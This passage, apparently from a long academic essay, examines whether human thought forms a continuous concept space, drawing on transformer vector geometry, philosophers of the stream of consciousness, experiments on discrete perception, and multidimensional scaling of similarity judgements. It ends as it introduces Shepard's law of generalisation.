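# Whether human thought moves through a continuous space of concepts, and how such a space can be defined for language models

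## The assumption and the five claims inside it

A concept space is a supposed space whose points or regions are human concepts, or states of thinking. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the idea to describe meaning geometrically, with similar concepts close together and a train of thought as a path through the space. The idea has spread to the study of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that each give a position in a space.

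*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more explicit statements of the assumption. It defines concept space as "an abstract semantic space that models human-level cognitive structures", including ideas, reasoning states and the subtasks of solving a problem. It then assumes that this space has a smooth geometric structure, so that a continuous curve can represent how thinking develops, and traces the assumption to William James, the psychologist who likened consciousness to a stream. The paper uses vectors from language models as a stand-in for human cognition. Its experiments measure only models, so the results cannot show whether human concepts form such a space.

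The assumption bundles at least five claims:

1. Experience flows without gaps.
2. Concepts lie at graded distances from one another, so that some pairs are closer than others.
3. Thinking is a path among concepts.
4. The space and the path are smooth, in the mathematical sense that a path has a velocity at every point.
5. The vectors inside a language model correspond to the space.

Each of the five claims can be true while others are false. A continuous signal can carry discrete units, as speech does. The sound wave has no gaps, yet English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as distinct categories, an example from the encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (Shea, 2024). Graded distances don't require movement. A road atlas can list the mileage between every pair of towns even if nobody travels, and someone who does travel may take a route with sharp corners. A model's vectors could also match human similarity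 judgements pair by pair even if nothing in a human head resembles a path.

The main rival to this view is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking combines discrete symbols by rules, much as a sentence combines words. Its defenders can accept that experience feels like a stream and that similarity is graded, but they dispute that thought follows a path and that the path is smooth.

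### What a concept is

In cognitive science, a concept is usually a mental representation, which is something physical in the thinker's brain that refers to things in the world. Shea adds that it must be something that can be combined with other concepts in deliberate thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either one in other thoughts. On an influential view, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. People have concepts of categories, but also of individuals, properties such as length, and numbers.

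Psychologists have often used the word "concept" for the body of information that a person keeps about a kind of thing, including its typical features, some remembered examples, and a small theory of what causes what. Shea distinguishes this information from the concept itself, and the distinction matters for geometry. A person planning to hunt birds and a person thinking of keeping them as pets use the same concept but draw on different information. They are at the same point in concept space if its points are concepts, but at different points if its points are bodies of information in use. On the second reading, each person may even be at a slightly different point each time birds come to mind, and gradedness is much easier to account for.

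The "reasoning states" in the definition by Zhou and colleagues are another candidate, since a stage in an argument presumably involves many concepts at once. A space of such stages is very different from a space for a single domain, which is a family of concepts, such as colours or dates, that vary together along shared dimensions. Evidence that colours form a continuum is therefore only weak evidence that the steps of a proof do.

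### How a sentence becomes vectors

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's illustration, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Language models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A German title of twelve words, for example, comes to 27 tokens.

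An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) uses the phrase "thanks for all the" to show how the transformer, the standard design for large language models, turns text into vectors. The phrase first becomes four indices into a fixed vocabulary, say 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each index selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first vector. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers. In the simplest design, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

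At this stage a word has the same vector in every sentence, apart from the adjustment for position. The model's layers change that. Each layer contains a mechanism called attention, which in simplified form computes

a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j,

where x_j is the vector of token j and the weights α_ij sum to 1, with larger weights for the tokens most similar to token i. The layer adds the result to the vector of token i, and a small network adds a further adjustment. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" may draw on both "chicken" and "road", because the word that would settle the matter ("tired" or "wide") has not come yet. A model may stack anywhere from 12 to 96 such layers, or more. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it and repeats the procedure.

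Activation space is the space of the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. Mathematically it has no gaps, since any list of 512 numbers is a point in it. But text can reach only finitely many of these points, because a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length allow only finitely many inputs, and each input yields one vector at a given layer and position. A continuous path drawn through the reachable points therefore includes points that no input produces, however dense the reachable points look.

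### Seven weekdays and a clock

A metric is a rule that gives every pair of points a distance. The distance must be the same in both directions, be zero only between a point and itself, and obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct distance. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) calls a concept or property that a model represents a feature, and defines it as a set with a metric and no further structure. The set may contain a single element, a tree of separate elements, or a continuous range of values.

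They give the dates of the year a circular distance, and the same formula works for the days of the week. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and let

d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 7 − |x − y|).

Sunday and Monday are then 1 apart, and no two days are more than 3 apart. The distance from Monday to Friday is 3, counting backwards through the weekend. Going via Sunday gives 1 + 2, so the triangle inequality holds, here as an equality. The days of the week therefore have a geometry, with neighbours, a cyclic order and a greatest distance, but they are not continuous, because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. Noon on Monday doesn't count, since it is a moment and not a day of the week.

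The time of day has the same kind of distance, min(|x − y|, 24 − |x − y|) in hours, so 23:00 is two hours from 01:00. But here there is always another time between any two different times. For example, 10:00:30 lies between 10:00 and 10:01, 10:00:15 lies between 10:00 and 10:00:30, and so on without end.

A set is dense if there is always another point between any two of its points. A dense set may still not be continuous, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals* (2005) credits to the mathematician Richard Dedekind. For example, a clock that could show only exact fractions of an hour would have another time between any two of its times. It could show 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and 1.4142 hours after midnight, and continue getting closer to √2 hours (about 1:24:51), but it could not show that moment itself because √2 is not a fraction. A continuous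 set has no such missing limit points.

In 1883 Georg Cantor defined a continuum as a set that is both connected and perfect. He called a set connected if one can get from any point to any other in finitely many steps, however small the permitted step. A set is perfect if its points are exactly its limit points, which are the points with infinitely many other points of the set arbitrarily close. The weekdays are not connected, since no step between two days is shorter than 1. The clock of fractions is connected but not perfect, and the full circle of times is both.

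For a theory of thought, the difference between a dense space and a continuous one is mostly mathematical convenience. No measurement of finite precision could reveal that a point such as √2 is missing from the space, and Dedekind remarked that space would keep many of its properties even if it were discontinuous. Evidence can bear on the difference between a discrete space and a dense one, because researchers can investigate, at least down to some resolution, whether a usable concept lies between two given concepts, or a meaningful state between two states of a model.

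### Paths, smoothness and matching spaces

Continuity also applies to maps, which are rules that take each point of one space to a point of another. A map f is continuous at a point a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) lies within ε of f(a) whenever x lies within δ of a. The map from moments to weekdays is not continuous at midnight. It gives Monday just before midnight and Tuesday just after, and these are one day apart, so no δ works for ε = 1/2.

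A path is a continuous map from an interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, into a space. A path into the set of seven weekdays must stay on the day where it starts, because reaching another day would take a jump. Similarly, if human concepts form a discrete set, thinking cannot follow a continuous path from one to another, however detailed the distances among them, unless the space also contains something between them. But every map from the weekdays into another space is continuous, because with δ = ½ the only day within δ of Monday is Monday itself.

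A smooth path is continuous and also has a derivative at every point. A clock hand that moves steadily forward until noon and then instantly reverses traces a continuous path, but the path isn't smooth because the hand has no defined velocity at noon. Zhou and colleagues need smoothness to talk about the velocity of reasoning, but they concede that no experiment can rigorously verify it, because language comes in discrete pieces. Fitting a smooth curve to the data doesn't verify it either, because some smooth curve passes through any finite sequence of points.

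A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point. The circle of times on a clock is a one-dimensional manifold because the times close to any given time, including midnight, look like a short piece of a straight line. A figure of eight is not a manifold because it looks like an X, not a line, near the crossing. Seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, form a manifold of dimension zero, but researchers who write about a "weekday manifold" mean a ring through those points.

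Mathematicians compare two spaces by asking how much of their structure a match between them preserves. A homeomorphism is a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions, so it can stretch and bend a space but not tear it. A round 24-hour dial is homeomorphic to an oval one but not to a straight timeline, because cutting the circle at midnight sends 23:59 and 00:00 to opposite ends. An isometry preserves every distance, and a scaled isometry multiplies every distance by the same constant, as enlarging the dial does.

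Modell and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a continuous one-to-one map leads from the values of a feature to directions in activation space. The set of values and the set of directions are then homeomorphic, so a circle of values gives a loop, and m discrete values give m discrete points. For the days of the week, any seven different directions would satisfy this, in any order. Preserving distances is a stricter requirement, and whether a model meets it depends on how distance is measured. If the days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, the straight-line distance between days two apart is 1.80 times that between neighbours, and for days three apart it is 2.25 times. Measured along the circle through the corners, the ratios are exactly 2 and 3, as the weekday metric requires. But almost all the points on that circle lie between the days, and whether those points mean anything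 is the question in dispute.

Real models contain something like this arrangement. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the weekdays in calendar order around a circle, and concluded that such circles reflect a continuous notion of time. If so, the circle covers all 168 hours of the week, and Monday evening lies between the points for Monday and Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that each named one of 22 clock hours and one of the seven days, and recorded the vector at the weekday's token.

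The hour did change the vectors, but 99.8% of the variation among the average vectors for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, early times shifted a day towards the one before and late times towards the one after. These shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The model thus appears to represent the day and the hour as two features with separate geometries. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are especially likely to show discreteness because they have only seven values, and they leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

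## The stream of consciousness and what it says about continuity

People who claim that experience flows without gaps usually cite William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argued against the associationists, followers of Locke and Hume who thought that the mind consists of simple, unchanging ideas that keep recurring in new combinations. He replied that no state of mind recurs exactly, because the brain has changed slightly by the time it hears the same piano note again. He also argued that these changing states run together, and he defined "continuous" as "without breach, crack, or division".

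William James could conceive of only two kinds of break within a single mind. Consciousness might stop altogether and resume later, or its content might change so abruptly that the new part had no connection with the old. By saying that thought feels continuous, he meant that consciousness after a gap in time feels as if it belongs with the consciousness before it, as part of the same self. He also meant that the quality of consciousness never changes absolutely abruptly from one moment to the next.

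The statement about time allows for real interruptions. James accepted that anaesthetics, fainting and epilepsy interrupt consciousness, and that such gaps may be more numerous than people suppose. He thought people don't feel them for much the same reason that nobody sees a hole at the eye's blind spot. After sleep, people usually know that they have been unconscious. But when Peter and Paul wake up in the same bed, each connects with his own past and never with the other's, because his own memories have a "warmth and intimacy" that his knowledge of the other man lacks. This kind of continuity is about ownership, and a diary with missing weeks has something like it because every entry belongs to the same writer.

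One objection to the statement about content is that a loud bang seems to cut consciousness in two. James answered that this confuses thoughts with the things they are about. Silence and thunder are separate events, but a person hears "thunder-breaking-upon-silence-and-contrasting-with-it", so some awareness of the silence carries over. He compared the transition to a joint in bamboo, which is not a break in the wood. He also rejected the words "chain" and "train" for consciousness because they suggest separate pieces joined together, and preferred "river" or "stream".

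The stream moves at an uneven pace, like a bird that alternately flies and perches. The perchings, or substantive parts, are mostly images that a person can hold in mind for a while. The flights, or transitive parts, are feelings of relation, such as a feeling of "if" or "but", that lead from one perching to the next. Each image also comes with a dim awareness of its relations to other things, including where the thought came from and where it is going. James called this awareness the fringe. Someone trying to recall a forgotten name has no name in mind, yet rejects wrong suggestions at once. The gap where "Spalding" should be also feels different from the gap where "Bowles" should be.

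### How close James came to a path

James drew thought as something like a path. In his diagram for the sentence "the pack of cards is on the table", a horizontal line represents time, with "every point for an instant". The whole sentence is present to the mind throughout, but the cards are most prominent early and the table later. For another sentence, "I am the same I that I was yesterday", he imagined a wooden frame with the words along the front, time along the side and a rubber sheet over the top. A ball sliding diagonally under the sheet makes a bulge that moves from the first word to the last.

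In modern notation, let p_t(s) be the prominence of part s of the sentence at time t. Each moment then has a profile p_t, and as t changes, p_t traces a path through the space of such profiles. The path is continuous if the ball moves without jumping.

However, one axis of this picture consists of the words of a single sentence. Another sentence needs another axis, and James gave no rule for the distance between the two thoughts, so the picture doesn't extend to a general space of concepts. He also thought that the route a thought takes to its conclusion matters little. If two people start from the same experience and reach the same conclusion, one in English words and the other in visual images, he considered their thoughts substantially the same. His view therefore gives little support to inferring meaning from the shape of the route.

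James's standard of continuity is also weaker than the mathematical one. He explained gradual change by brain processes that take time to die away. When process c becomes active, a and b are still fading, so the total state is abc. Suppose the next two states are bcd and cde. Each shares two of its three elements with the state before it, so no change is absolutely abrupt in his sense. But the three states are discrete, with nothing between abc and bcd.

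James himself believed that mental states shade into each other without any steps. He reasoned that changes in the brain are never absolutely discontinuous and that every change, however small, brings an equal change in feeling. His thunderclap example does not establish this physiological hypothesis, which is bold because the brain might change in many ways that make no difference to experience.

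### Concepts cut out of the flow

James thought concepts were discrete, which is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of a smooth concept space. In the chapter on conception, he wrote that concepts form an "essentially discontinuous system", which translates the flux of perception into "a set of stagnant and petrified terms". His example is a sheet of white paper that someone finds scorched black. The paper and the person's state of mind have both changed, but the concept of white has not turned into the concept of black. If it had, the person could not judge that the paper used to be white.

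James treated reasoning in the same way. He wrote that concepts can stay or cease to be, and that "there is for them no middle way". A person finds out that 13 is prime by comparing it with the multiples of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and seeing that it differs from them all, not by watching one concept grow into another.

James's *Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911), an unfinished textbook published after his death, says that "percepts are continuous and concepts are discrete". It also explains how the two chapters of the *Principles* fit together. The act of conceiving belongs to the flow of feeling, but concepts are discrete from one another in what they mean. Someone's state of mind may therefore shade gradually from thinking of white to thinking of black without either meaning changing. James also didn't think that adding more concepts could fill the gaps. If a thinker tries to connect two concepts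 by putting a relation between them, the relation becomes a third item, with a gap on each side.

I don't think his argument proves that concepts are discrete, though. It shows at most that each concept is fixed, which is also true of the points in a continuous space. When paper darkens from white to black, its colour moves through the greys, but no shade of grey turns into another. There could in principle be a separate unchanging concept for every shade.

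A stronger argument starts from his requirement that a thinker know whether they mean this or that, and that a concept is imperfectly formed if they don't. Nobody can tell arbitrarily close greys apart, so people can hold only a limited number of concepts of grey that meet the requirement, however many shades there are. A defender of continuous concepts would have to drop the requirement and accept concepts that the thinker cannot distinguish from their neighbours.

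By the end of his life, James also had doubts about the continuity of experience. *William James and the Epochal Theory of Time* (Field, 1983) describes how he moved from believing that experience flows unbroken to believing that it comes in discrete units. One of his reasons was that, because the senses have thresholds, a person notices either a change of some definite size or no change at all. James concluded that acquaintance with reality grows by "buds or drops of perception".

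His other reason was Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Achilles runs twice as fast as the tortoise and gives it a lead of one inch. While he covers that inch, the tortoise moves half an inch, and while he covers the half inch, it moves a quarter. The distances he must run add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 inches, so at two inches a second he should catch the tortoise in one second. James knew this, but he objected that Achilles would have to complete an endless series of stages one after another, and an endless series has no last stage. He wrote that anyone who actually crosses a continuum "can do so by no process continuous in the mathematical sense".

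Most philosophers and mathematicians would now reject this argument. The stages take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, so together they take one second. Finishing them requires only that every stage is over by then, and there need not be a last stage. The point about thresholds still holds, but it concerns what people can notice.

James could still call experience continuous because he distinguished two senses of the word. The one he attributed to mathematicians is only density, meaning that between any two elements there is another. In the perceptual sense, something is continuous when its parts are next neighbours "with absolutely nothing between". Consecutive days are continuous in this second sense, since Tuesday starts exactly where Monday stops, and a stream of experience made of drops can be too.

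### Bergson, Peirce and Husserl on the line of instants

Henri Bergson, a French philosopher whom James came to admire, objected to drawing time as a line. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he argued that the units that make up a number must be identical. To count sheep, we ignore their differences and set them side by side, if only in imagination. Bergson thought that people do the same to their own states of mind when they measure time. In a passage that Field quotes, he complained that "we project time into space", so that succession becomes a line or chain whose parts "touch without penetrating each other".

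Bergson called time as people live it "duration". The introduction to the English translation of *Time and Free Will* describes it as "a succession without distinction", whose elements run into each other and never recur. In a tune, for example, each note sounds the way it does partly because of the others. Bergson's answer to Zeno follows from this. The track Achilles runs along can be divided anywhere, but his running is a single act and doesn't consist of the positions he passes.

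Bergson would therefore reject a curve parametrised by real numbers as a picture of thinking, because it assigns a separate state to each number, which is the juxtaposition he objected to. One could reply that a smooth curve is more than a row of points, since its velocity at any moment depends on the positions just before and after. Bergson would presumably have answered that velocity is still a relation between separate positions.

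Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician and a friend of James, believed in continuity more than any of them. His essay *The Law of Mind* (1892) introduced the name "synechism" for the tendency to treat continuity as of prime importance in philosophy. It proposed a single law of mind, that "ideas tend to spread continuously" and to affect certain other ideas. He reasoned that an idea wholly in the past could not affect a present one, so the present must contain a little of the past.

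On Peirce's account, consciousness at any moment covers an infinitesimal interval, which is longer than zero but shorter than any ordinary length of time. Each interval begins at the middle of the previous one, so the two overlap. To make this plausible, he imagined a surface that is half red and half blue and asked what colour the boundary is. He argued that a single point on the boundary has no colour, but the area immediately around it is half red and half blue. In the same way, the present is half past and half to come. He also wrote in a manuscript that a point of time is only "the ideal limit which, in the division of time, we never reach".

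The real numbers contain no such intervals. A real number that is at least 0 and smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on must be 0. Peirce could have used real numbers to date the moments of a train of thought, but he would have said that they leave out what holds the moments together. In later work he denied that any collection of points makes up a true continuum. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to do calculus rigorously with infinitesimals, so Peirce's use of them was not a mistake. But a curve over Robinson's numbers is a different object from the curve that Zhou and colleagues use.

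The German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who had written his doctoral thesis in mathematics, came closest to accepting that thought moves along a curve. In lectures from 1905 on the consciousness of time, he asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that each moment of hearing has three aspects. The primal impression is of the note sounding now, retention holds on to the notes just past, and protention anticipates what comes next. Retention differs from ordinary memory because the note never quite left awareness, so it doesn't have to be brought back. As the melody goes on, each retention becomes part of a later retention and sinks further into the past.

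Husserl drew this as a diagram, with a horizontal line for the succession of moments and other lines showing how past moments sink away. A mathematician could read it as a curve on which every point carries a profile of just-past and expected notes, rather like James's rubber sheet. Husserl would probably have accepted this reading but warned that no phase could exist alone. The phases are limits we abstract from the flow rather than parts that make it up.

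James also thought the present has a width, and compared it to a saddle from which we look both ways in time. Field reports that he put the width at about twelve seconds. If the present is anywhere near that wide, the stream would feel gradual even when its input is not. Suppose an input jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0, and experience reflects the input's average over the last 12 seconds. The average is 3/12 = 0.25 after 3 seconds, 0.5 after 6 and 1 after 12. It is continuous but not smooth, because its slope changes suddenly from 0 to 1/12 at the start and back to 0 at the end. So overlapping moments can explain why a stream has no jumps, but they don't guarantee that it has a velocity at every point.

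### People who find gaps

People report different things when they introspect. The British philosopher Galen Strawson, in *The Self* (1997), reported that when he is alone and thinking, his consciousness keeps restarting after brief but complete unconsciousness. James's treatment of unfelt gaps doesn't cover this case, because Strawson says he notices the restarts.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *There Is No Stream of Consciousness* (2002). She argued that people who ask themselves whether they are conscious always find that they are, but that the question may itself produce the experience they report. She also drew on experiments about change blindness. In one, by Ronald Rensink and colleagues (1997), a photograph alternated with an altered copy, each shown for 240 milliseconds with an 80-millisecond blank between them. Viewers often needed many seconds to find even a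 large change. Blackmore took such findings as evidence that the rich, continuous visual stream people believe in is an illusion. I think they are better evidence against the richness than against the continuity, since a sparse stream could still have no gaps.

A person absorbed in reading may notice a clock striking only at the fifth stroke, yet be able to work out that four have already sounded. Bergson used this experience as evidence for duration. He thought that the listener had heard the first four strokes all along, that they had melted together like the notes of a tune, and that the listener counted them only afterwards. A sceptic like Blackmore thinks there is no fact about whether those strokes were in the stream of consciousness before the person noticed them. The listener remembers the same thing on either account, so the memory isn't evidence for one over the other.

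The philosopher Barry Dainton, who defends the stream in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), has replied that thoughts are only one part of experience. When they stop and start, bodily feeling, mood and perhaps some traffic noise continue. Strawson's gaps would then be gaps in only one strand of the stream. Dainton also holds that successive stretches of experience share parts. For example, someone who hears the notes C, D and E hears C-D and then D-E, and the same experience of D is part of both.

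This seems to me a good defence of the stream, but it does little to show that concepts form a continuous space. Traffic noise and the feeling of sitting in a chair may well keep consciousness continuous between two thoughts, but they do not lie between the two concepts in any sense that a theory of meaning needs. Strawson could therefore be right that conceptual thought jumps, even if he is wrong about consciousness as a whole.

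Neither James nor Strawson can settle by introspection whether the stream of consciousness is continuous. James admitted that transitive states are nearly impossible to observe, because stopping one to look at it turns it into something else, as a snowflake turns into a drop in a warm hand. He compared the attempt to turning up a gas lamp quickly enough to see the darkness, and thought it unfair of doubters to demand that he produce such a state. But if introspection can't catch the transitions, it can't show that they are continuous either. Strawson has a similar problem, since nobody could observe a moment of complete unconsciousness while it lasted. Measurements of how a decision unfolds over a fraction of a second avoid this problem, but they don't measure what the stream feels like.

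### Does perception come in frames?

Some psychologists have looked for discreteness in experiments. *Is Perception Discrete or Continuous?* (VanRullen and Koch, 2003) reviews the evidence, and one of its main examples is the continuous wagon wheel illusion. In films, a turning wheel can seem to go backwards because the camera takes only a limited number of pictures a second. Some people see the same reversal when they watch a regular moving pattern directly under steady light, which would make sense if the visual system took snapshots too.

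Suppose 10 spokes pass a given point each second and an observer takes 13 snapshots a second. Between snapshots, the wheel moves forward by 10/13 (0.77) of the distance between spokes. Because the spokes look alike, this can't be told apart from a backward movement of 0.23, and the observer tends to see the shorter, backward movement. In general, the wheel seems to reverse when the number of spokes passing per second is between half the snapshot rate and the full rate.

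VanRullen, Koch and Leila Reddy tested this in 2005. They varied the pattern's spacing and speed, and found that the illusion was strongest when about 10 cycles passed per second, whatever the spacing. It almost vanished when observers attended to something else. The results fit a model in which attention samples motion between 10 and 20 times a second.

Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman had already offered a different explanation in 2004. They showed observers two identical moving patterns at once, and the patterns usually seemed to reverse at different moments. If the brain sampled the whole scene in snapshots, both would have reversed together. The researchers proposed instead that detectors for the two directions of motion compete, and that the ones for the wrong direction occasionally win. Defenders of sampling can reply that attention samples each object separately, but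 they then have to give up the idea that consciousness as a whole advances frame by frame.

In *All in Good Time* (2020), Michael Herzog and colleagues give a different argument for discreteness, based on postdictive effects, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. In an experiment by Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog (2019), observers watched a central line, followed by pairs of lines progressively further out on either side, which they saw as two streams spreading from the centre. If the upper and lower halves of one line were slightly misaligned, all the lines in that stream looked misaligned. If a later line had the opposite misalignment, the two cancelled out, and observers could not report either one separately, however hard they tried.

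This compulsory merging lasted up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the observer. A continuous process with a long memory could also produce merging of that duration, but the results favoured fixed windows because merging depended on when the lines appeared relative to the start of the display. With a fixed window of 450 milliseconds, misalignments at 0 and 400 milliseconds should merge, while misalignments at 400 and 500 should not, although they are much closer together. If the window slid along continuously, the second pair should merge too, because only the interval between the misalignments would matter.

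Herzog and colleagues concluded that perception has two stages. Unconscious processing runs continuously and with fine timing, and at the end of each window it produces one conscious percept. The percept can represent movement and duration as features, the way it represents colour, so a person may become conscious of half a second of motion all at once. On this account, conscious perception is discrete in time but still seems continuous to the person. Dainton could accept much of this as an account of how the brain produces a stream.

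Critics have questioned whether frames exist at all. In a 2018 review, Peter White found that the evidence did not consistently support any particular frame length. For example, 13 snapshots a second means one every 77 milliseconds, while Herzog's windows can be nearly six times as long. White also pointed out that rhythms in brain activity do not show that perception is rhythmic. Even rhythmic perception need not be discrete, because sensitivity could rise and fall smoothly ten times a second. I think the fixed windows are the most serious evidence against a continuous stream so far. But that evidence comes from special displays of lines, and extending it to someone working out a proof would take a further argument.

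### Why no observer could see the difference

Even a perfect theory of perception would leave some questions about continuity open. Suppose a process x(t) moves continuously at a speed of at most v, and a second process y(t) copies x every τ seconds and stays still in between. The two are never more than vτ apart. If vτ is smaller than ε, an observer who cannot distinguish states less than ε apart therefore cannot tell the continuous process from the jumping one.

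For example, suppose a lamp brightens by 10% of its initial brightness each second, and a viewer cannot notice differences below 2%. If the lamp brightens in steps every 77 milliseconds, each step is about 0.8%, and the viewer sees a steady glow. If it brightens every 450 milliseconds, each step is 4.5%, and the viewer may well see it jump. Observation can therefore give positive evidence that a process is discrete, but evidence for continuity only shows that any steps must be smaller than a certain size. Better instruments can rule out smaller steps, but no observation of this kind can rule out all of them.

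The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom James cites on the continuum, showed that only three separate weights can produce an impression of gradual change. A weight of 10 grams feels the same as one of 11, and 11 feels the same as 12, but 10 and 12 feel different. Poincaré thought the mathematical continuum was invented to remove the apparent contradiction in such cases, where A equals B and B equals C but A does not equal C.

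Introspection is an even weaker test of continuity than watching the lamp. The viewer can, at least in principle, look more often than the lamp changes, but a person introspecting has no second consciousness with which to check between frames. They therefore could not notice a pause between two frames, however long it lasted.

Velocity is harder to determine than continuity. The process y(t) stays within vτ of x(t) at all times, yet its velocity is zero except at the jumps, where it has none. Similarly, adding a vibration, ε sin(ωt), to a smooth process changes its position by at most ε, but the vibration's velocity reaches εω, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing ω. With ε = 0.01 and ω = 1,000, the vibration's top speed is 10 units a second. An observer who can report on the stream only to within ε therefore cannot tell how fast it is moving at an instant, or whether it has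 a velocity then at all. They can estimate its average speed over a longer stretch, but this doesn't distinguish a smooth stream from one that jumps, since both have an average speed.

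## Building a space from judgements of similarity

The claim that concepts lie at graded distances from one another is easier to test than the claim that experience flows, because psychologists can ask people to compare things rather than observing thoughts as they change. People may rate how similar two countries are, sort animals into groups, or say whether two signals were the same. In the last case, signals that people often confuse are treated as highly similar. In 1957, for example, Ernst Rothkopf presented pairs from a set of 36 Morse code signals to 598 people and recorded how often they judged the two to be the same.

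Multidimensional scaling turns judgements of similarity into a map. Each item becomes a point, and a computer moves the points until similar items are close together and dissimilar items are far apart.

### From ratings to a map

*Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (Kruskal, 1964) gave the method a precise goal. Kruskal assumed only that distance on the map rises with dissimilarity, so a pair rated 8 need not be twice as far apart as a pair rated 4. The second column of this table shows hypothetical ratings of the dissimilarities among four animals.

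| Pair | Rating | Distance on a line | Nearest rising sequence | Distance in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| dog–wolf | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| cat–tiger | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| tiger–wolf | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| dog–tiger | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| cat–wolf | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |

The program needs a starting arrangement, so put the cat, dog, tiger and wolf at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The distances in the third column should never fall as the ratings rise, but they drop from 2 to 1. The program therefore finds the closest sequence that never falls, which here means replacing the four middle distances with their average, 1.5. It then computes the stress, a measure of how badly the map fits:

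stress = √( Σ (d − d̂)² / Σ d² ),

where d is a distance on the map and d̂ is the corresponding number in the rising sequence. Four distances miss by 0.5, so the top sum is 1. The bottom sum is 20, and the stress is √(1/20), or about 0.22. Dividing by Σ d² stops the program from improving the fit by merely shrinking the map.

Next, the program moves each point slightly in the direction that lowers the stress, and repeats this until no small move lowers it further. It can get stuck in a poor arrangement, so researchers usually try several starting points. The order tiger, cat, dog, wolf has a stress of only 0.18, but no arrangement on a line has zero stress. The cat and the wolf are the most dissimilar pair, so they would have to be at the two ends. The four lowest ratings would then force both the dog and the tiger to the exact midpoint, even though that pair has a rating of 7.

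A plane allows a perfect fit. With the cat at (0, 0), the dog at (3, 0), the tiger at (0, 5) and the wolf at (5, 4), the distances in the last column rise with the ratings, and the stress is zero. The stress stays at zero if the wolf moves to (5, 4.2), so the ratings of four animals don't determine the map exactly. With more items, the map has to satisfy many more comparisons, and the points have much less room to move.

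### What a good fit proves

The existence of a map proves almost nothing. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 1, of Cuba and Russia as 2, and of Jamaica and Russia as 8. No map can have these distances, because the route from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba would be 3, shorter than the direct route of 8. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so a researcher may add a constant to every rating. Adding 5 gives 6, 7 and 13, and the three countries fit exactly on a line.

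The same method works for any finite table of dissimilarities. Adding a large enough constant makes all the numbers nearly equal in proportion, and n points at nearly equal distances always fit in n − 1 dimensions. Three points form a triangle, for example, and four form a tetrahedron. Ten concepts therefore always have an exact map in nine dimensions, even if someone filled in the table at random.

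A good fit in few dimensions is evidence because it could have failed. *Metric Transformations of the Real Line* (Tingley, 1985) cites a result by Paul Erdős and L. M. Kelly that, for any number of dimensions, some sufficiently large tables of dissimilarities have no map that preserves their order. The classic success is with colours. In data that Gösta Ekman published in 1954, people rated the similarity of all 91 pairs of 14 colours. The psychologist Roger Shepard later found that a two-dimensional map, with only 28 coordinates, fits these ratings well. The colours form a ring in order of hue, with violet near red, although the program was given no information about hue.

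Even so, the map contains only 14 points, and the reader adds the ring through them. Researchers can check the ring for colours by showing people an intermediate shade, but for the four animals, the point halfway between cat and dog has no obvious meaning.

Some similarities don't look much like distances. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) reproduces an analysis by Shepard and Phipps Arabie of the similarities among the numbers 0 to 9. They looked for overlapping groups of numbers, rather than positions on a map, and gave each group a weight. The similarity of two numbers is the total weight of the groups they share, plus a constant. The numbers 3 and 9 are both multiples of three (0.279) and both odd (0.202), for a total of 0.481. But 3 and 4, neighbours on the number line, share only the group of smallish numbers (0.146). A map would need several dimensions to reproduce this, and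 there would be little reason to expect anything between its points.

### Shepard's law

Shepard used maps of this kind to look for a law of generalisation, which is the tendency to expect of a new thing what one has learned about a similar one. In 1987, he proposed that the probability of generalising falls roughly exponentially with distance:

g(d) = e^(−kd).

If k is 0.7, for example, each extra unit of distance cuts the probability in half.

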